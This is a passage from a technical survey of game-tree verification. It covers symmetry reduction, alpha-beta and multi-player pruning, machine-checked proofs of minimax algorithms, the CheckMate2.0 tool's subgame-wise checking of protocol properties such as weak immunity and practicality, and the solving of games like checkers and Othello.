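Suppose first that a player has a winning strategy in the quotient. On each turn in the original game, the player uses the orbits visited so far to find the orbit the strategy moves to next, then moves to a state in that orbit. Such a move always exists. The quotient has the move because some state u equivalent to the current state has a move to some v in that orbit. A symmetry that takes u to the current state takes v to a successor of the current state, and that successor is in the same orbit as v.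 So the player can follow the strategy, and every resulting line of play is equivalent to a winning one.

The other direction is harder, because a strategy in the original game may treat equivalent states differently. For each sequence of orbits, the proof selects one history that passes through them and that the original strategy allows. The quotient strategy then makes the same move as the original strategy does after that history. The proof must also show that every line of play in the quotient matches one in the original game. For finite play, it does this one move at a time. For infinite play, it uses König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node has an infinite path. Games like tic-tac-toe always end, so they need only the finite argument.

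Vester extends the result to claims about coalitions by treating the coalition as one player and everyone else as the other. The extended result covers all of ATL*, a richer version of the alternating-time temporal logic that Jamroga and colleagues used. Weak immunity also fits the theorem, except for the honest moves.

In one of Vester's examples, two players move a token on an infinite grid, so there are infinitely many states. One player chooses the move when the token is in an even row, and the other when it is in an odd row. The claims to check mention only whether the column number is odd. Shifting the grid by an even number of rows or columns changes neither who moves nor whether the column is odd, so the quotient has four states, one for each combination of odd and even row and column. An exhaustive check, which could never finish on the full grid, can finish on the quotient.

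Vester's thesis reports no implementation. Jiao and Zhou (2017), in *System Reduction Based on Symmetry in Game Model Checking*, applied symmetry reduction to ATL and tried it on tic-tac-toe and small-board Go. In tic-tac-toe, rotations and reflections can reduce the positions a checker explores from 5,478 to 765 at best. In Go, the same symmetries reduce the number of positions by at most a factor of eight, which helps less because Go has far more positions and the factor doesn't change how fast their number grows with the board.

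### What breaks a symmetry

The simplest case where symmetry reduction becomes unsafe is a payoff that treats part of the board differently. Suppose X earned more for winning along the top row than along any other line. Of the eight symmetries, only the identity and the left-right reflection would preserve the payoffs. Since 136 of the 5,478 boards are their own left-right mirror image, the number of boards up to symmetry would be (5,478 + 136)/2 = 2,807 instead of 765. A program that still used all eight symmetries would merge a top-row win with a left-column win and could report the wrong value.

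An honest history usually breaks more of the symmetry. Every complete game of tic-tac-toe lasts at least five moves, and no symmetry except the identity keeps more than three squares in place. So no rotation or reflection preserves the honest history, whichever complete game the designers choose.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because in a zero-sum game a verifier can again check the honest history node by node and use the symmetric table for the branches that leave it. If X is supposed to start in the centre, the other eight first moves fall into two orbits, so two stored values show whether X would gain by deviating. The verdict on one honest history also holds for every equivalent one. The 255,168 finished games form 31,896 orbits, so checking all of them as possible honest histories would take an eighth of the runs.

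A property that singles out one player allows fewer symmetries. When a program checks whether voter 3 can prove how they voted, it can interchange the other voters but not voter 3. With five voters, that leaves 24 of the 120 symmetries. If a claim must hold for every voter, the program can check it for one and rely on symmetry for the rest. Checking collusion resilience again requires a record of who has deviated, so a symmetry that renames players must rename them in that record too.

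Symmetry reduction causes the same problem for practicality as merging positions does, because an indifferent player can no longer play differently at a position and at its mirror image. Vester gives a related example for Strategy Logic, in which a formula can hold one player's strategy fixed across several claims about the others. One player can move to either of two equivalent states, and the other player's fixed strategy gives a different reply at each, so the first player can reach either of two goals. The quotient merges the two states, so the reply must be the same and the first player can reach only one of the goals. The remedy is the same as for merged positions, except that the verifier stores one set of attainable payoffs per orbit.

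Other systems are only partly symmetric to begin with, for example because one of several otherwise identical users has priority. Emerson and Trefler, in *From Asymmetry to Full Symmetry*, show that some nearly symmetric systems still have a reduced version that behaves the same way, up to renaming. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry* goes further by using a compact representation that records where the symmetry fails, which lets a checker handle asymmetric systems and properties that distinguish equivalent states. Both works concern systems in general. For a game, any such method would also have to preserve what each player can force against the others.

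## Which branches can be skipped without changing the answer?

Merging and symmetry reduction keep a program from solving the same subgame twice. Pruning lets it skip subgames it has never solved in any form, because no result in them could change the answer.

### One good move, every reply

To show that a player can force a result, a program needs only one good move at each of that player's nodes but must check every reply at each of the opponent's nodes. To show that X can avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, it picks one opening move, checks all eight replies, picks one answer to each, checks the six replies to each answer, and so on. This takes at most 384 finished games, as shown in the count of weak-immunity conditions, and the same proof for O takes at most 945. The two sets share exactly one game, in which both players follow their strategies. So 1,328 of the 255,168 finished games are enough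 to prove that tic-tac-toe is a draw.

Alpha-beta search, which dates from the late 1950s, is the standard pruning method for two-player zero-sum games. *Alpha-beta-conspiracy search* (McAllester and Yuret, 2002) describes its purpose as finding one strategy for each player. The strategy of the player who wants a high value puts a lower bound on the value of the game, and the opponent's strategy puts an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the value is known.

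This gives the least work that can settle a game's value. Suppose A and B take turns, A moves first, and each of the d turns offers b moves. A's strategy fixes A's moves and leaves B's ⌊d/2⌋ turns open, so it leads to b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. (The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up.) B's strategy leaves A's ⌈d/2⌉ turns open and leads to b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves. The two strategies share one leaf, so the minimum is

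b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1.

With three moves per turn and four turns, the minimum is 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 of the 81 leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed this minimum in 1975, and Pearl's *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* credits it to a 1969 paper by Slagle and Dixon. A program can check fewer leaves if the result is the best payoff the game allows. If A can force a win, for example, the program only needs to check A's winning strategy, because no other result could be better for A.

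### Alpha-beta search on nine leaves

In this game, A makes one of three moves and B makes one of three replies. The numbers are A's payoffs, and B wants them to be low.

```
A --- left ----> B ---> 5, 7, 6
 \
  \-- middle --> B ---> 3, 6, 1
   \
    \- right --> B ---> 8, 4, 9
```

The program reads the leaves from left to right:

| Leaf | B can hold A to | A is already sure of | What the program does |
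|---|---|---|---|
| left, 5 | 5 | nothing yet | continues |
| left, 7 | 5 | nothing yet | continues |
| left, 6 | 5 | nothing yet | records that left is worth 5 |
| middle, 3 | 3 | 5 | skips 6 and 1 |
| right, 8 | 8 | 5 | continues |
| right, 4 | 4 | 5 | skips 9 |

The game is worth 5, and the program has read six leaves. It never calculates that the middle move is worth 1, because showing that the move is worth at most 3 is enough to reject it.

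In a deeper tree, the program passes two numbers down as it goes. Alpha (α) is what A is already sure of getting somewhere on the current line of play, and beta (β) is what B is already sure of holding A to:

```
value(node, α, β):
    if the game is over:   return A's payoff
    if A is to move:
        v = -∞
        for each move:
            v = larger of v and value(next node, α, β)
            α = larger of α and v
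            if α ≥ β:   return v
    else:
        v = +∞
        for each move:
            v = smaller of v and value(next node, α, β)
            β = smaller of β and v
            if α ≥ β:   return v
    return v
```

The search starts with α = −∞ and β = +∞. The range between them is known as the window.

The search passes α and β down through every level, so a bound found near the root can cut off a branch many moves later. Suppose A is sure of 5 at the root. The program tries another move for A, a reply by B and a second move by A, and then finds that B can hold A to 4. It can skip B's other replies at that node, because A's second move is worth at most 4. If A has a different second move worth more than 5, A will choose that instead. If A has none, B's first reply holds A to 5 or less, so the new root move is no better than the one that guarantees 5. This is called a deep cut-off.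 The cut-offs in the small tree are shallow, because the bound comes from the node directly above.

### What move order decides

The program must read at least 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 of the small tree's nine leaves. It would have read exactly five if it had looked at the 4 before the 8. If it had tried A's moves in the order middle, right, left, it would have read all nine, because each move would have been better than the last and no bound would have been tight enough to cut anything.

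Alpha-beta search examines the minimum number of positions if it always tries the best move first. A program doesn't know the best move before searching, so it guesses. Chess programs try captures early, and many programs store the best move from an earlier search in the transposition table and try it first when they search that position again.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha-Beta* page gives an example with 40 moves per turn and eight turns. The tree has 6,553,600,000,000 leaves, and a perfectly ordered search reads 5,119,999 of them. A random order falls in between. Pearl showed that if the leaves have random, distinct values, a search with b moves per turn behaves as if each turn offered about 0.925 × b^0.747 moves. For b = 40 that is about 14.5 moves, compared with 6.3 under perfect ordering, so a randomly ordered search reads roughly two billion leaves over eight turns. Compared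 with a search without pruning, a randomly ordered search can look about a third further ahead in the same time, and a perfectly ordered one can look twice as far.

Pruning works better when leaves can have equal payoffs. Pearl also reports that for almost all trees whose payoffs come from a discrete set, the search behaves as if each turn offered only √b moves. This is useful in verification, where the question is often yes-or-no and each leaf therefore has one of only two payoffs.

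Even with perfect move ordering, the number of leaves to check grows exponentially. With three moves per turn, the minimum is 161 leaves for eight turns and 13,121 for sixteen. Pruning can at best halve the exponent, because a strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, and the opponent has half the turns.

No rule for cutting branches can skip more leaves than alpha-beta search if the program reads leaves in a fixed order and never returns to a branch it has skipped. *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* (Korf, 1991) gives a short proof. Suppose alpha-beta search reads a leaf that another method skips. At that point α must be less than β. If we delete every branch the search hasn't reached yet and give the leaf a value between α and β, that value becomes the value of the whole game, so the other method gets the wrong answer.

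### Three or more players

All of this relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. Luckhardt and Irani (1986), in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games*, extended backward induction to any number of players with a procedure called max^n. They proved that the result is an equilibrium, but concluded that a program can't skip whole subtrees. Even if the program knows player 2 can get 6 at some node, it can't infer what player 1 would get there. They could only skip calculating some individual payoffs. In a three-player game of Nim, searched three moves deep, their program calculated 24 payoffs instead of 39.

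Korf found that two mild assumptions restore some pruning. No payoff may fall below a known minimum, which can be set to zero by shifting all the payoffs, and the payoffs at a leaf may not add up to more than a known maximum. Suppose that maximum is 9 and player 1 is already sure of 3. The program tries another move for player 1 and finds that player 2 has a reply leading to payoffs of (1, 7, 1). Player 2 will get at least 7 there, which leaves at most 2 for player 1. Player 1 will never choose that move, so the program can skip player 2's other replies.

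Deep cut-offs still fail. In Korf's example, the total is again 9:

```
player 1 --- b ---> (5, 2, 2)
   \
    c ---> player 2 --- d ---> player 3 --- e ---> (2, 2, 5)
                \                  \
                 \                  f ---> ?
                  \
                   g ---> (6, 1, 2)
```

Player 1 is sure of 5 from b. After d, player 3 can get 5 by choosing e, so player 1 can get at most 4 from anything below d. The leaf f can therefore never be the outcome of the game, but it can't be skipped, because its payoffs can change the outcome. If f is (3, 0, 6), player 3 would choose f over e, which would leave player 2 with 0 after d. Player 2 would choose g instead, and player 1 would get 6. If f is (2, 3, 4), player 3 would choose e, player 2 would choose d, and player 1 would stay with b and get 5. An unread reply can't change the outcome this way with two players, because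 B would choose it only if it was worse for A, and making one branch worse for A can never raise A's payoff further up the tree.

In the best case, shallow cut-offs reduce the number of moves searched per turn from b to about (1 + √(4b − 3))/2. For ten moves that is 3.5, close to the 3.2 of two-player search. In the average case, if each leaf divides a fixed total at random, the saving disappears as the tree gets deeper. A cut-off needs two players whose guaranteed payoffs add up to the whole total, but payoffs tend to even out towards the root. When three players can each expect about a third, any two together have only about two thirds. Korf also proved that any method that reads leaves in a fixed order must read every leaf that shallow pruning reads.

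Sturtevant, in *Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn*, got further by adding up all the players' guaranteed scores. Suppose the scores at every leaf total 10, and player 1 is sure of 5, player 2 of 3 from an earlier reply, and player 3 of 2. No unread leaf at player 3's node can be the outcome, because all three players would have to score more there than they are already sure of, and the total would exceed 10. To rule out Korf's problem as well, the program has to be on player 2's last reply, with no g left to switch to. Another version skips the branch without waiting for the last reply, and returns to it only if a later reply turns out better for both player 2 and player 1.

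With n players and perfect move ordering, this reduces the effective number of moves per turn from b to about b^((n−1)/n) when b is large. In six-move-deep searches of three-player Chinese Checkers that considered only the ten most promising moves at each turn, it cut the average from 1.2 million nodes to 100,000. That is close to the 84,927 nodes that perfect ordering would give.

Pruning can also save more in real games than in Korf's random model. Sturtevant and Korf (2000), in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, tested 200 trees from Sergeant Major, a three-player card game in which players win tricks. Shallow pruning alone reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 100. So did a method that relies on a score that can only go up, like the number of tricks a player has won. A hybrid of the two reduced the number by another factor of 19.

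They also tried treating the game as a contest between one player and everybody else, which they call "paranoid". Full alpha-beta search works again because this game has only two sides, and it was three times better than the hybrid. The paranoid assumption is doubtful as a prediction of how people play, since opponents don't usually gang up on one player. But it fits weak immunity exactly, because a player who follows the honest strategy must avoid a loss whatever the others do.

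The counting argument from two-player games also applies to three-player games. With three moves per turn and six turns, the tree has 729 leaves. Showing that one player can avoid a loss requires checking 3^4 = 81 of them, because the proof must cover every move on the other players' four turns. Showing that the others can force that player to lose requires only 3^2 = 9, since the player has just two turns.

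### Payoffs that don't add up to a constant

Protocol games are rarely zero-sum, even with two players. In Market Entry, a price war costs both companies money, so the payoffs can add up to anything from −2a to p. Korf's assumptions allow the sum to vary, but the wider its range, the less a bound on one player's payoff limits another's.

*Leaf-Value Tables for Pruning Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Sturtevant, 2005) replaces the bound on the total with a list of the payoffs that can occur. For example, a two-player game might have four possible results, (5, 1), (9, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5). If player 1 is already sure of 5 and player 2 can answer another move with (2, 4), the old bound is too loose to rule that move out. The payoffs never add up to more than 12, so player 1 could still get as much as 8, and the program would have to keep searching. With the list, the program can skip the rest of the branch,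 because the only result player 2 prefers to (2, 4) is (1, 5), so player 1 gets at most 2. In three-player Spades, another trick-taking game, such lists reduced the number of nodes by two orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier methods. The program needs the list in advance, which is easy when a game has a few kinds of ending and harder when every leaf has its own expression.

Skipping tied moves can also change the answer. Korf's program always keeps the first of two equally good moves, so it finds only one equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, it would miss one of the two equilibria. Finding one is enough for choosing a move, but a verifier that checks practicality must determine whether any equilibrium produces the honest history. It can therefore skip a branch only if the branch is strictly worse for the player who would have to choose it.

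### Proofs checked by machine

The rules for cutting branches are short but easy to get wrong, and a mistake usually produces a plausible wrong value instead of crashing the program. Several researchers have therefore proved the algorithms correct with software that checks every step of the proof.

Nipkow (2024), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify alpha-beta pruning. A search with a window from α to β doesn't always return the true value. It must do so if the true value lies strictly between α and β. If the true value is α or less, the search may return any value of α or less, and if it is β or more, any value of β or more. At the root the window covers all possible values, so the answer is exact.

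Programs differ in what they return when the value falls outside the window. In the nine-leaf example, the program searched the middle move with α = 5 and stopped at the leaf 3. The true value is 1. The code above is "fail-soft" and returns 3, while a "fail-hard" version returns 5, the edge of the window. Earlier work had credited fail-soft with a stronger guarantee than fail-hard, that the answer lies between the true value and the edge. Nipkow proved that fail-hard has the same guarantee and that both versions search the same nodes. Fail-soft's only advantage is that its answer is sometimes closer to the true value and never farther from it.

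He also proved that the method works for values that can't all be ranked, provided they form a distributive lattice, a structure with well-behaved versions of "larger of" and "smaller of". Payoffs containing variables can form one. Whether p/2 is larger than a depends on the values of p and a, but a program can keep "the larger of p/2 and a" as an expression and continue. A zero-sum game with such payoffs could therefore be pruned without first splitting it into cases, though the expressions would be longer.

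The work turned up one faulty program, in John Hughes's much-cited 1989 paper *Why Functional Programming Matters*. Nipkow thought the program looked too simple and suspected that it pruned too little. Hughes confirmed this by comparing it with the standard algorithm on test cases. Its answers were correct, but it read more of the tree than necessary, so a proof that covers only the returned value wouldn't have caught the problem.

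*The Why and How of Deductive Program Verification* (Filliâtre, 2026) teaches students to build a game player, such as one for Othello, with verified alpha-beta pruning.

### Cut-offs, tables and a depth limit

Combining pruning with a transposition table can cause errors, because a cut-off gives only a bound on a position's value. In the example, the middle position is worth at most 3. If the program stored 3 as the exact value and reached the same position by another route where A was sure of only 2, it would wrongly calculate that A could improve to 3. The program therefore labels each table entry as exact, a lower bound or an upper bound.

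Programs for large games search to a depth limit, a fixed number of moves, and estimate the value of the position they reach there. A search that needs to look only two moves ahead may then find a stored entry from a search four moves deep. The deeper entry should be more reliable, but using it mixes depths, so the final answer may not match a search to any single depth.

*Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) defines an answer in this situation as correct if it is an acceptable alpha-beta result for some tree, called a witness. The witness must contain every node down to the required depth. Below that depth it may continue in some places and stop in others, but at each node it must include either all the moves or none. If the program searches to the end of the game, the only possible witness is the whole tree, and the definition reduces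 to the ordinary one.

They checked two published algorithms with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The version on Wikipedia passed. Its proof takes about 850 lines and holds even if table entries disappear or change at any moment, as long as the remaining entries are valid. Real tables drop or overwrite entries when they run out of space.

The other algorithm, from a 1986 review by T. A. Marsland, failed. The two differ mainly in how they use a stored bound. The Wikipedia version uses one only if it settles the position immediately and otherwise ignores it. Marsland's version also uses it to narrow the window. In the counterexample, a search two moves deep starts with the window (0, 5) at a position that the table lists as worth at least 3, from an earlier search four moves deep:

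1. Marsland's version raises α from 0 to 3.
2. A's first move leads to 0.
3. After A's second move, B can reply with 2 or 1. The program reads the 2, sees that it is below 3, and skips the 1.
4. It returns 2.

A search of exactly two moves gives 1, and a search of the full tree gives 4. These are the only two searches that could justify a result, so 2 is unjustified. In the Wikipedia version, 3 isn't enough to settle a window that reaches 5, so the algorithm searches normally and returns 1. Wesselink and colleagues also show that the problem can arise in a search that starts with an empty table.

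Marsland's version may still be useful for playing games, and a looser definition might fit it. The fault comes from mixing results from searches of different depths. When every search runs to the end of the game, a stored lower bound of 3 and a new search that can't beat 3 describe the same tree, so together they prove that the value is exactly 3. A verifier that never estimates values can therefore narrow the window safely.

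The remaining differences between the two algorithms mattered less. Wesselink and colleagues added them to the Wikipedia version one at a time and repeated the proof. The algorithm stayed correct when it kept deeper entries instead of overwriting them, and when it returned fail-soft values. Labelling results by comparing them with the current α instead of the original one was correct only after they changed the order in which the program checks the three labels. They verified more than 15 variants of minimax search.

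## What is gained by checking subgames one at a time?

Backward induction and alpha-beta search both work out small parts of a game and pass the results up the tree. The 2024 version of CheckMate by Rain and colleagues instead encoded the whole game in one formula, and it couldn't check practicality for the full tic-tac-toe tree in eight hours. Bocevska and colleagues rebuilt the tool as CheckMate2.0, which checks subgames separately and combines the results. The solver now only compares payoffs, for example by looking for positive values of a and p that make p/2 negative, and no longer has to choose players' moves.

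### Why a yes or no is not enough

Storing only a yes or no for each subgame gives wrong answers when the results are combined, even in Market Entry. Suppose the honest history is (n), so M should stay out. If M enters, E can start a price war that leaves M with −a, so the subgame after entry isn't weakly immune. A program that stores only "no" for this subgame would find at the root that M can move into an insecure subgame, and would report that the whole game isn't weakly immune. In fact it is, because an honest M never enters, and an honest E can share the market if M does. The program would miss this because it hasn't recorded that only M can lose in the subgame.

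In their experiments, Bocevska and colleagues found both secure and insecure subgames inside both secure and insecure games. An insecure subgame is enough to make the whole game insecure only if the subgame lies on the honest history. If the honest history were (e, i), M would have to enter, so M's possible loss in the subgame would make the whole game insecure.

For practicality, a yes or no is even less useful. Every subgame off the honest history is practical, because backward induction always finds some equilibrium there. The players further up need to know what payoffs those equilibria give them. CheckMate2.0 therefore passes up different information for each property:

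| Property | What the program needs to know about a subgame |
|---|---|
| Weak immunity | which players can make sure they don't lose |
| Collusion resilience | which groups the other players can stop from gaining |
| Practicality, on the honest history | whether the rest of the honest history is practical |
| Practicality, off the honest history | all the payoffs that subgame perfect equilibria can produce |

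### The rules for each property

For weak immunity, the program takes one player at a time. These are the rules for a player j:

| Node | j can avoid a loss if |
|---|---|
| Leaf | j's payoff is at least 0 |
| Another player moves | j can avoid a loss after every move |
| j moves, on the honest history | j can avoid a loss after the honest move |
| j moves, off the honest history | j can avoid a loss after at least one move |

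For collusion resilience, the program checks one group at a time. A leaf is safe against a group if the group's total payoff there is no more than its total on the honest history. When a member of the group moves, every branch must be safe. When an outsider moves, the honest branch must be safe if the node is on the honest history, and otherwise one safe branch is enough. The program needs the honest payoffs before it starts, since the honest leaf may be outside the subgame it is checking.

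To check practicality off the honest history, the program uses the earlier rule for sets of payoffs. A payoff from one branch survives if every other branch has a surviving payoff that is no better for the player who moves. On the honest history, the program tracks only the honest payoff, which survives if it survives after the honest move and every other branch has a payoff that is no better for the player who moves than the honest one.

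In Market Entry with honest history (n), the rules work like this:

- Weak immunity for M: M moves at the root, so only the honest leaf matters, and M gets 0 there.
- Weak immunity for E: both of M's moves matter. E gets p if M stays out and can choose p/2 if M enters. The program doesn't need to look at the price war.
- Collusion resilience against M: M gets 0 by staying out, and E can hold M to −a after an entry.
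- Collusion resilience against E: M makes the honest move, so only the honest leaf matters.
- Practicality: the subgame after entry passes up the set {(p/2, p/2)}. M prefers p/2 to 0, so staying out isn't practical.

### Several groups, one defence

Weak immunity requires one joint strategy that protects every player, but the program can check each player separately because whether a player can avoid a loss depends only on that player's own moves. The program can then combine the moves it finds for each player into a joint strategy.

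Bocevska and colleagues state a theorem that collusion resilience can also be checked one group at a time. This is true for two players, but not for three or more, because an outsider may need different moves against different groups. Here is a small counterexample. The players are A, B and C, B never moves, and in the honest history A stays:

```
A --- stay ---> (0, 0, 0)
 \
  go ---> C --- x ---> (-1, 2, -1)
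           \
            y ---> (1, -2, -1)
```

If C plans to play x, A and B can gain 1 together when A goes. If C plans to play y, A can gain 1 alone. Neither plan prevents both gains, so the honest history isn't collusion resilient, and the formula in the 2024 version would have no solution. But under the group-by-group rules, x is safe against A, and y is safe against A and B together. No other group can gain, so the history passes as collusion resilient.

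The proof relies on an earlier claim by Brugger and colleagues that if collusion resilience fails, some group has a plan that beats every defence. No group in this game has such a plan.

The mistake doesn't affect any published verdict, because all the games with three or more players in the experiments failed collusion resilience, and failing against one group is enough for a "no". But a "yes" for a game with three or more players would mean only that the honest players could stop any one group if they knew who was in it. To apply the full definition, a program could record who has deviated, as it must when it merges positions, and choose honest moves that work against every group containing those players.

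### Where the check can stop early

Weak immunity is a yes-or-no game between one player and all the others, so the program can skip branches as alpha-beta search does, stopping at the first move that decides the result at a node. Along the honest history, it checks only the player's honest move. The same shortcuts work for collusion resilience with the roles swapped.

The savings are largest when a property fails early. In the three-player routing game, which has 21,688 nodes, CheckMate2.0 refuted weak immunity after visiting 16 nodes and collusion resilience after 430, but it visited 7,084 to confirm weaker immunity. With more players, confirming a property can require visiting most of the tree, because each player's check follows different branches. To confirm weaker immunity in the five-player unlocking phase, the tool visited 32,429 of the 36,113 nodes.

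The practicality check visits every node. At nodes off the honest history, the program needs the payoffs from all branches to decide which to keep. On the honest history, it could in principle work back from the end and stop at the first branch that gives a player a reason to deviate, but the published algorithm computes the results for all of a node's branches before comparing any of them.

### The full tic-tac-toe tree

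CheckMate2.0 confirmed weak immunity for the full tic-tac-toe tree in 5.3 seconds, after visiting 18,026 of its 549,946 nodes. It visited the same number to confirm collusion resilience. The checks for X and O shared only the ten nodes on the honest history, because they visit different nodes once a player deviates.

A better order of moves could reduce the visits further. If the program always tried a good move first, it would need at most 1,266 nodes to show that X can avoid a loss and 3,610 to show the same for O. Together, the two sets contain 4,866 different nodes, about a quarter of the number it visited.

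Fewer visits wouldn't make this check much faster, however, because the tool probably spends most of the time reading the tree from a file. These are the times for weak immunity:

| Game | Nodes in the tree | Nodes visited | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, three players | 21,688 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Tic-tac-toe, smaller tree | 58,748 | 1,345 | 0.56 |
| Tic-tac-toe, full tree | 549,946 | 18,026 | 5.28 |

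In all three games, the tool took about 10 microseconds per node in the tree, however few nodes it visited.

Checking practicality took 36.5 seconds. The check visited each of the 549,946 nodes once and made 527,198 solver calls. The smaller tree took 3.9 seconds, so the time grew 9.3-fold while the number of nodes grew 9.4-fold. With the 2024 version, the time grew far faster than the number of nodes.

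CheckMate2.0 didn't merge repeated or symmetric positions in the full tree, so the tree's size and repetition didn't make the earlier timeout unavoidable.

### Finding attacks and defences

When a property fails, the tool can also produce the attack. For weak immunity, it records other players' harmful moves, then walks down the tree from the root. It follows the honest move when the victim moves on the honest history, every possible move when the victim moves elsewhere, and a recorded harmful move when another player moves. If the honest history in Market Entry is (e, i), E attacks M by starting a price war.

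Listing all attacks helps protocol designers fix several problems at once. For the five-player unlocking phase, CheckMate2.0 found every violation of weak immunity in 2.1 seconds, while the 2024 version took 1,989 seconds. For practicality in the three-player routing game, CheckMate2.0 took 291 seconds and the 2024 version took 3,034.

When a property holds, the tool can also write out a strategy that proves it. This slows the check for practicality, because the tool must store a strategy for each surviving payoff in each subgame. For the full tic-tac-toe tree, the check took 277 seconds instead of 37.

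The tool can also suggest extra assumptions that would make a property hold, by collecting the cases where it fails and ruling them out. For example, if Market Entry is given with no assumption about a, the tool would suggest that a be at least 0.

### A game too large to store

The four-player routing game has about 144 million nodes. Its file would have exceeded the 200 GB of disk space that Bocevska and colleagues had set aside, so they generated and checked the game in pieces.

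Players lock money in one phase of the game and unlock it in another. Whenever the generator reached the start of the unlocking phase, it built the subgame from there, checked it, kept the results and deleted the subgame. The 1,440 subgames averaged about 100,000 nodes each. The remaining tree had 1,836 nodes, of which 396 were ordinary nodes and 1,440 were leaves that held the stored results. It took up about 60 MB, and CheckMate2.0 could check it directly.

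The verdicts were the same as for three players:

| Property | Four-player routing |
|---|---|
| Weak immunity | no |
| Weaker immunity | yes |
| Collusion resilience | no |
| Practicality | no |

In the model, an honest user can therefore lose only a negligible amount, but some group of users can profit by deviating. Bocevska and colleagues don't report how long the check took.

Checking subgames one at a time saves memory, but the program still has to generate every subgame at least once. The approach also saves work when the designers change one subgame, because the program only has to recheck that subgame and the nodes on the path above it. This doesn't apply if the change affects the honest payoffs, because checking collusion resilience means comparing every leaf with them.

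### Case splits repeat the work

When the assumptions don't determine whether a comparison holds, CheckMate2.0 restarts from the root, once assuming it holds and once assuming it doesn't.

The order in which the program checks moves can cause unnecessary splits. Suppose that in Market Entry a is positive, p can be any number, and the honest history is (e, i). To check weak immunity for M, the program goes to E's node and tries E's moves. If it tries the price war first, it finds that M gets −a and returns "no" after visiting three nodes. If it tries sharing first, it can't determine whether p/2 is negative, so it restarts, assuming that p/2 is at least 0. It then finds that sharing is safe and moves on to the price war, which brings the total to seven visits.

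Splits matter most for practicality:

| Practicality check | Nodes | Node visits | Solver calls | CheckMate2.0 (s) | 2024 version (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, A closes alone | 221 | 568 | 1,454 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Closing, A proposes and B signs | 221 | 14,353 | 38,220 | 2.14 | 0.35 |
| Routing, unlocking phase | 36,113 | 36,113 | 46,636 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Routing, three players | 21,688 | 416,156 | 569,418 | 33.2 | 34.7 |
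| Tic-tac-toe, full tree | 549,946 | 549,946 | 527,198 | 36.5 | over 28,800 |

In the closing game where A proposes a fair division and B signs it, CheckMate2.0 made as many visits as 65 passes over the whole tree would take, and ran for about six times as long as the 2024 version. Bocevska and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of splits.

The older version needed only one solver call, which means a single strategy works for all allowed payoffs, so the splits weren't necessary to reach the verdict. CheckMate2.0 made them because it works out the complete set of surviving payoffs in every subgame off the honest history. To do that, it has to settle comparisons that may not affect whether the players would follow the honest history.

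In the three-player routing game, repeated visits cancelled almost all of the gain. The tool made more solver calls than it did for the full tic-tac-toe tree, which has 25 times as many nodes.

Collusion resilience can also be slower to check, even without many splits, because the program repeats the check for each group. In a four-player game about dividing treasure among pirates, it checks 14 groups on a tree of only 79 nodes. The check took 0.041 seconds, compared with 0.029 for the 2024 version.

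### Repetition the method leaves in place

One reason Bocevska gives for checking subgames separately is that identical subgames, such as the eight in the closing game, need to be solved only once. But the published algorithms go through every branch without checking whether they have already solved the same subgame. Users who know where the copies are can avoid some of this repeated work by solving the subgame once and inserting its result wherever it occurs.

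Searching all of tic-tac-toe with the table of solved positions and canonical forms described earlier would take 2,271 visits instead of 549,946. The table works because two histories that lead to the same board have the same payoffs below them. The winner earns w minus a small penalty s for each move, the loser's payoff is the negative of that, and the board shows how many moves the players have made. The program would also have to generate positions as it needed them, or it would still spend several seconds reading the full tree.

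CheckMate2.0 doesn't use symmetry either, so the modeler has to apply it when building the tree. Rain and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on modeling that the smaller tic-tac-toe tree treats equivalent moves as one, such as the four possible corner openings. The program that generates this tree is 56 lines longer than the one for the full tree. If a modeler wrongly treated two moves as equivalent, the tool would check the wrong game without warning.

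Checking players and groups separately makes it fairly simple to add a table of results. For positions off the honest history, an entry for weak immunity would need the position and the player, and an entry for the group-by-group check would need the position and the group. The program already computes the sets of payoffs that make merging safe, which would help make the table practical.

A table could also reduce the work caused by case splits. If the program has settled a subgame without making a new assumption, the result stays valid when it adds one, because the assumption only narrows the range of possible payoffs. CheckMate2.0 could therefore keep such results when it starts again from the root, and revisit only the subgames that contain an unsettled comparison and the nodes above them. The published algorithm discards these results and repeats the checks for players it has already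 found to be safe.

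## How far have these reductions carried exhaustive solving of larger games?

Game programmers have combined merging, symmetry and pruning for decades, often on games far larger than any of the protocol models. Their results show how much these methods can reduce the search, but "solving" a game can mean several things.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues distinguish three levels of solving a game in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not necessarily how to achieve it. In Hex, where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, the first player can always force a win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise.

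A weak solution can leave out most of a game's positions, as the proof that tic-tac-toe is a draw did, while a strong solution has to cover them all. Of the properties the verifier checks, weak immunity is like a weak solution and practicality is closer to a strong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers weakly, and Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, did the same for Othello. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the result of every position in Connect Four:

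| Game | Positions | Examined | Solution | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | all of them | strong | handling positions in sets |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 1.4 × 10^14 | weak | pruning, plus a table of endgames |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | weak | pruning, with good guesses about the result |

The counts of examined positions for checkers and Othello include repeat visits, and the total for Othello is an estimate.

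### Checkers from both ends

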